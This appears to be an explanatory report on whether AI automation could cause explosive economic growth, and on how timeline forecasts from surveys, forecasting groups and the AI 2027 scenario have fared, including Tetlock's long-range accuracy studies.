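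The automation figures are shaky. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their baseline, machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half as high as ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

According to Davidson, William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an economic singularity in American data and found none. Davidson takes this as a reason to doubt that growth will explode before about 2041. One sign would be a rise in capital's share of income, the part that goes to the owners of machines. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, that share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, but growth did not speed up, so the rise alone is weak evidence of an approaching explosion.

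### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold production back "weak links". As an example, Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive.

How much the weak links matter depends on σ, which here measures how easily cheap goods replace scarce ones. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even when machines do most tasks for free. If s is the share of spending on tasks that become free, output is multiplied by

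(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Suppose half of all spending goes on tasks that machines learn to do in unlimited amounts for free, and the other half on tasks that nobody can speed up. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives 2 to the power of 1, so output only doubles. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

The formula assumes that workers and equipment stay on the same tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu let them move to others. If half of all tasks become free, the other half can have twice as many workers, so output rises fourfold instead of twofold. The table shows results from both methods.

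| Elasticity (σ) | Half free, nobody moves | Half free, workers move | 90% free, nobody moves | 90% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Over fifty years, most of the workforce could move as workers retrain or young people choose different careers. The columns in which nobody moves are therefore a better guide to the first few years of a rapid change than to the whole period.

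All these gains depend on machines producing unlimited output for free. If AI could supply only nine times as much input as before, full automation would raise output at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run no more than 100 million simulated workers, so people would first have to build far more of it. A hundredfold rise in output would average just under 10% a year if it took fifty years, and more than 30% a year only if it took less than about 18.

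Narrower automation would bring small gains. Software is about 2% of American output, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Automating half of all paid work, which Jones and Tonetti use to represent everything people do at a computer, would raise output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

They also simulate the coming decades, with research becoming more automated. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, roughly double the historical American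 rate, so its dates are already too early.

In the slower version, growth after 2075 depends on whether machines ever learn every task. If they do, growth explodes, but if they never learn the last 3%, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. The two paths are nearly identical for the first 75 years, so half a century of ordinary growth would not show which one the economy was on.

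Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that even the faster version automates work too slowly. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the version of the paper that the post discusses, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. The dates are the weakest part of the simulations, because Jones and Tonetti base them on past rates of automation. An AI that learned most office work within a few years would have no precedent in their data.

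Scarcity also makes the remaining work more valuable. Genewein and colleagues note that tasks still requiring people would become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. That pressure might soon produce robots that can rewire an old house. It would have less effect on work that customers want a person to do, such as running a kindergarten or playing professional sport.

### How easily automated goods replace scarce ones

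Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. He thought there was more than a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and more than a one-in-three chance that growth would explode if it did. Progress since 2021 might make the arrival of such AI much more likely, but even if it were certain, his estimate for explosive growth would be not much more than a third unless he also raised the second probability. Erdil and Besiroglu called the odds about even.

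They disagree with economists such as Jones and Tonetti mainly about weak links. Coey (2026) says the same of the wider debate in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Regulation, energy and land could also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would gain so much by allowing AI. They point to the industrial revolution, when England tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, but smugglers evaded the restrictions for decades. Davidson adds that one country without restrictions on AI might be enough for explosive growth.

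The disagreement over weak links is about the value of σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from research on how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. They think only values below about 0.33, which would include Jones and Tonetti's, would prevent a massive rise in output, and they consider such values probably too low.

The evidence does not clearly favour either. The range of 0.45 to 0.87 is for substitution between capital and labour, which looks easier than substitution between tasks because firms also replace labour by giving machines tasks that people used to do. The elasticity between tasks may therefore be closer to Jones and Tonetti's value. On the other hand, past data come from an economy in which most tasks were essential. Davidson suggests that firms might reorganise their work so that they no longer need the tasks machines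 can't do, which would reduce the bottleneck without automating those tasks.

If AI and robots could do literally every task, σ would no longer determine whether growth explodes. σ matters most if people keep a small but essential share of the work. With σ at 0.3, making 90% of tasks free multiplies output by 27 once workers have moved to the remaining tasks, which is an average growth rate of less than 7% a year over fifty years. With σ at 0.75, output is multiplied by 10,000, or about 20% growth a year.

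Economists may be able to narrow the range as AI makes some services much cheaper. If σ is below 1, the share of spending on those services should fall as their prices fall, because people will use the savings to compete for what is still scarce. If the share rises, cheap AI services are replacing scarcer ones, and weak links will hold growth back much less than Jones and Tonetti expect.

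## Forecasts for the next five to fifty years, and how past forecasts fared

Most theories of explosive growth assume that AI will eventually do nearly all human work, but they don't include a date. Forecasters' dates range from 2027 to the end of the century. They disagree about the pace of progress, but they also define the event differently, and some made their forecasts two years before the latest evidence.

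### The next five years

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all six authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would let it automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

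Their main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, but others who read it were less confident. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), published before METR's assessment, cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

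Sceptics have also made checkable predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. If METR is right about Anthropic, that prediction already looks doubtful, although what counts as meaningful is open to dispute.

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone, has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. As of 26 July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,800 people for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. This is a single system that can pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test (convincing a judge in conversation that it is human), solve word puzzles that require common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game with limited practice. The median forecast from about 1,900 people was October 2032 for a stronger system, which must also pass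 a harder Turing test and assemble a model car. Neither system would necessarily be able to do most jobs.

Governments have mostly preferred describing scenarios to predicting dates. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD group of mainly rich countries, describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The Northlines reports that the paper treats all four as plausible. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Such scenarios help officials plan, but together they cover so many outcomes that almost no outcome could prove them wrong.

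In the OECD's lowest scenario, progress stalls, and the AI of 2030 can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but it makes things up and relies on people to give it context and check its work. On METR's test tasks, the best models had already passed that level by November 2026, with a time horizon of about a working week. But the description still fits quite well in OpenAI's own research, where agents fail at more than half of tasks of two to four hours.

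Five-year forecasts of disruption are rarer. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a panel of 272 experts whom MIT researchers questioned in late 2025. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10%. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A $100 billion loss is about a thousandth of yearly world output, so an event could count as a catastrophe without visibly affecting growth.

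### How the AI Futures model produces a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is built around effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. It first estimates how much effective compute AI would need to become an "automated coder", defined as the point where a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Cheaper and faster coding speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster. The model then tracks AI's research taste, or its ability to choose good experiments, until AI can do all of the research and this feedback loop runs without people.

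The hardest step is deciding how much effective compute an automated coder needs. At first the group relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours today and doubles every 3.6 months. It would then reach a working month in summer 2027, a working year in summer 2028 and a working century in summer 2030. A forecaster can get any of these dates from the same data by choosing a different threshold. The dates would also come sooner if the doubling time shrinks, and people disagree strongly about whether it will.

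In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at those companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they subtract 1, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

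For example, suppose AI now makes engineers twice as fast, an uplift of 2, and the amount by which the uplift exceeds 1 doubles every six months. The uplift will be 17 after two years and 65 after three. If the forecaster sets the threshold at 17 when the correct threshold is 65, the forecast date will be one year too early. If the doubling actually takes 12 months, the uplift will take four years to reach 17 instead of two. The doubling time therefore matters more than the threshold, and estimates of it depend largely on what employees say about their own productivity.

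Nobody knows the right values, so each forecaster gives a range for every input, and the computer runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. The probability of reaching a milestone by 2028 is the share of runs that reach it by then.

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's ranges were the most aggressive in the group. Even so, fewer than 4% of his runs had AI speeding up overall progress in November by a factor of 1.7 or more, the figure the group derives from METR's assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

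The group responded by discarding every run that did not match the 1.7 figure, and compared the result with several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each ECI point adds to AI's help | July or December 2027 |
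| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending what staff report about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

These dates all fall within about a year and a half of each other, but they are not independent, because they rely heavily on data from one company. Anthropic's pace may have risen only 1.3-fold, which wouldn't surprise METR. If so, and if AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.2-fold, and Greenblatt's forecast was right.

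The February date deserves the least weight. Fewer than one run in 25 matches the evidence, and the matching runs have unusual combinations of inputs. A result so unlikely under the model also suggests that something is wrong with the model. If the same result had a 20% chance under a rival model, the evidence would favour the rival by at least five to one. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw and reached no strong conclusion. When they discarded runs in which AI was not already speeding up progress by about 1.2 times in May, the dates became later.

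### Ten and twenty years

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. It published its fourth in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, when the best public model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish much less.

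Researchers in the survey estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. The table adds the later rounds and further figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which describes the 2023 round of 2,778 researchers.

| Year of survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that every occupation can be fully automated |
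|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for tasks moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by 17 years in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Researchers evidently changed their minds after seeing what the new models could do.

The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest round it is 56 years later, 2098 rather than 2042. AI Impacts does not fully understand why, though the two questions use different definitions and wording. Quoting only 2042 as the view of AI researchers leaves out the much later date that researchers gave when asked about occupations.

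The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for numerical predictions and later scores them, as Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* explains. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the institute's April and May panel forecasts for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the experts' median year for its arrival is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, is 2047.

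The assumption makes those dates look earlier than they are. The experts gave an 80% chance of arrival this century, and an even chance of arrival by 2050 if it comes at all. Together, those estimates imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so the year in which the overall chance reaches 50% must be later.

Different definitions explain little of the gap between this panel's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's, because AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would meet the institute's standard or come very close. Lifland and colleagues give such AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The panel answered half a year before METR's assessment, but unless its members have since changed their minds drastically, the two groups disagree about how soon AI that helps with research will lead to AI that can do everything else.

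Looser definitions produce much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about AI that can match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said that such AI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. About half thought it would take a fundamental discovery. On AI that improves itself with little human involvement, 26% said it already exists and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. With so few respondents these percentages are rough, but they show that researchers disagree about whether these kinds of AI already exist.

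For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was between 2040 and 2050. Thirteen years later, the expected date is roughly the same, despite the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

### Fifty years

Few forecasts extend fifty years ahead, and they conflict. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2075. Researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave less than a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 20% chance that general AI will not arrive this century.

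The same institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and experts predicted risks to humanity over the next century, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. The longest-range forecasts can't be scored within most participants' lifetimes. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* calls the tournament one of the first attempts to apply short-range forecasting methods to such long periods.

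The best-known forecast of economic growth comes from *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (2018) by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus. They surveyed experts and estimated that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Fifty years of 2.1% growth would make people 2.8 times as rich. Growth one standard deviation lower would make them 1.6 times as rich, and one standard deviation higher, 4.8 times.

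If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this forecast implies almost no chance of decades of growth at 30% a year. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%, and Erdil and Besiroglu called it about even. A wider margin of error around 2% would not reconcile these views, because one side is extending the trend of the past two centuries and the other thinks AI could end the conditions that kept growth steady. Someone unsure which side is right should expect either growth near 2% or explosive growth, with relatively little probability in between. Neither side predicts an average of the two, such as 6% a year for fifty years.

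### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2022, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI would achieve on difficult tests. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 2022 tournament's questions about benchmarks. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that score in July 2025. On three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts, AI had by June 2025 reached scores that superforecasters had given a 7% to 20% chance and the experts a 21% to 44% chance.

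Superforecasters are good at resisting excitement, which usually helps because most dramatic predictions fail, but here the habit seems to have hurt them. Even the experts underestimated progress, and in a 2026 report the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating it.

AI researchers made similar errors in the surveys. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. In March 2026 Cotra described agents that had already written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), projects that would have taken people weeks or months.

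Cotra's own forecast for 2026 shows how hard it is to correct such errors. In January she guessed that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. No model had passed that mark by early March, but because ten months remained, she called her guess much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models would reach about 50 hours by the end of December, so her first guess looks too low by roughly a factor of two and her revised one too high by about the same factor.

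### Forecasts that were too fast

Once they had learned to expect rapid progress, some forecasters overestimated it. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. In a separate survey, forecasters expected 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. It suggests that overshooting shouldn't lead forecasters as a whole to change their views much, partly because people disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

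The same forecasters who were too optimistic about test results underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies in 2025 by a factor of about two.

On Metaculus, the forecast date for weakly general AI has moved later. Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, the median was around 2026, or three years away. In July 2026 it was still two years away. The delay may be due more to the question's requirements than to slow AI progress, because one system has to pass all four tests, including a conversation with a judge, and somebody has to organise them, which developers have little reason to do.

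Bold public predictions have often failed. *2025 in AI predictions* checks several with 2025 deadlines. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the post marks as mostly false. Another forecaster had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but if OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations holds up, he was less than a year too early.

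The most famous failed forecast is much older. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If his 1965 forecast also took four times as long as he expected, machines would be able to do any work by 2045, which happens to be close to the medians in today's surveys. One chess match is no basis for a forecast, but it does show that a predicted event can still happen decades after its deadline.

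### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the most detailed forecast of rapid progress, so it is the easiest to check. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story, with numerical forecasts in its appendices. In the story, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and improves itself to superintelligence by the end of the year.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, suggests treating it as a scenario at the 80th percentile for speed. It was never the writers' median forecast. By then Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and other members of the team had later dates. The story's details were less likely still. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular way AI's goals develop in the story. Gary Marcus dismissed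 the story as science fiction, according to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It compared actual with predicted progress on each quantity and found that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

That figure depends on choices the group made. It averaged by category rather than by prediction, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative. A plain average of the predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. The result for the 80% time horizon is either 1.04 or 0.66, because the graph in the original scenario contained an error and did not match the group's model. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, though the leading company was up to two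 months ahead of its rivals, instead of three to nine as in the scenario.

Critics thought the 65% figure was too generous. Second Thoughts points out that it mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Progress in how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure most relevant to an intelligence explosion, was only 17% of what the group had predicted.

Nine months later the group reached the opposite conclusion, calculating that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier figure came largely from surveys and METR's trial with programmers, and the later one from METR's work at Anthropic, so part of the reversal comes from better access to evidence. Revenue is also ahead of the scenario, which had the leading company earning $55 billion a year by 2026. Anthropic's sales of about $17 billion in the third quarter are equivalent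 to $68 billion a year.

The group's expected dates have swung just as widely. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. According to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), the new central dates were May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, all the forecasters settled on 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, which is a harder milestone.

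In December the group had moved its dates later, a main reason being that it lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's assessment contradicts that change, so the original scenario has held up better than the revision, at least on this point. But the forecast has moved by several years in each direction within twelve months, so its margins of error should be wide, and the next large piece of evidence could easily move it back.

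### Accuracy over 25 years, and what it implies for fifty

Famous successes and failures are poor evidence about long-range forecasting in general. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that believers and doubters each list the past predictions that support their view. A proper experiment on long-range forecasts takes at least ten years to produce a result.

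Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, started a study of long-range forecasts in 1988 and extended it in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether particular borders would change. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly and have known causes, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of being right.

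They scored each forecast as

(f − x)²

where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows average scores over all three periods.

| Topic | Always giving the average frequency | Specialists | Generalists |
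|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.08 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.13 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Some forecasts can remain accurate for 25 years. Specialists' forecasts of nuclear proliferation had less than half the error of forecasts based only on how often such events happen. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, but both groups beat forecasts based only on frequency. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that, at 25 years, a specialist would rate a country that became a nuclear power as riskier than one that did not about 97% of the time, and a generalist 89%.

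The sample was small. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries openly became nuclear powers. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so they rounded the probabilities of most unlikely events down to zero. Tetlock and colleagues are surprised that they had results worth reporting.

Forecasts were also less accurate the further ahead they reached. In their analysis, the error on borders started at about 0.03 and grew by 0.005 for every additional year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would be 0.28 at fifty years, worse than answering 50% to every question. The error on nuclear powers grew less than half as fast and would be about 0.13 at fifty years for generalists. These estimates are rough because they extend a straight line to twice the length of the data, but they suggest that the value of a fifty-year forecast depends heavily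 on the subject.

AI is much harder to forecast than borders or nuclear weapons. Fewer than a quarter of the borders changed in 25 years, and forecasters already knew in 1997 which ones were in dispute. The leading AI methods have changed several times in the past 25 years, and few people in 2001 would have named language models as the likely route to general ability. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons probably came from knowing about slow and visible causes, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Some influences on AI are also slow and visible, including power stations, chip factories and the size of the working population. Forecasts of those may hold up for decades, but these factors do not determine when somebody finds a better algorithm.

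People also misjudge how probabilities add up over long periods. If the chance of an event is p in every year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

A 1% chance each year becomes 39% over fifty years and 63% over a hundred. Many people give estimates that barely rise with the length of the period, or add up the yearly chances until they pass 100%. This calculation can check whether someone's short and long forecasts are consistent. A person who gives general AI a 5% chance of arriving in any year should put it at 23% within five years, 40% within ten, 64% within twenty and 92% within fifty. Someone who thinks it unlikely within fifty years would need a yearly chance below about 1.4%, or a reason why the chance will fall over time, such as the limits on computing power that may arrive around 2030.

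Forecasts that AI will eventually do most work are more robust than forecasts of when it will, because they do not depend on getting each decade right. They still depend on the chance of it happening in any given year, which cannot be estimated by counting past cases because there are none. In 1997 Tetlock asked about the use of nuclear weapons in war over the next 50 and 100 years, and nobody can fully score those answers until 2097.
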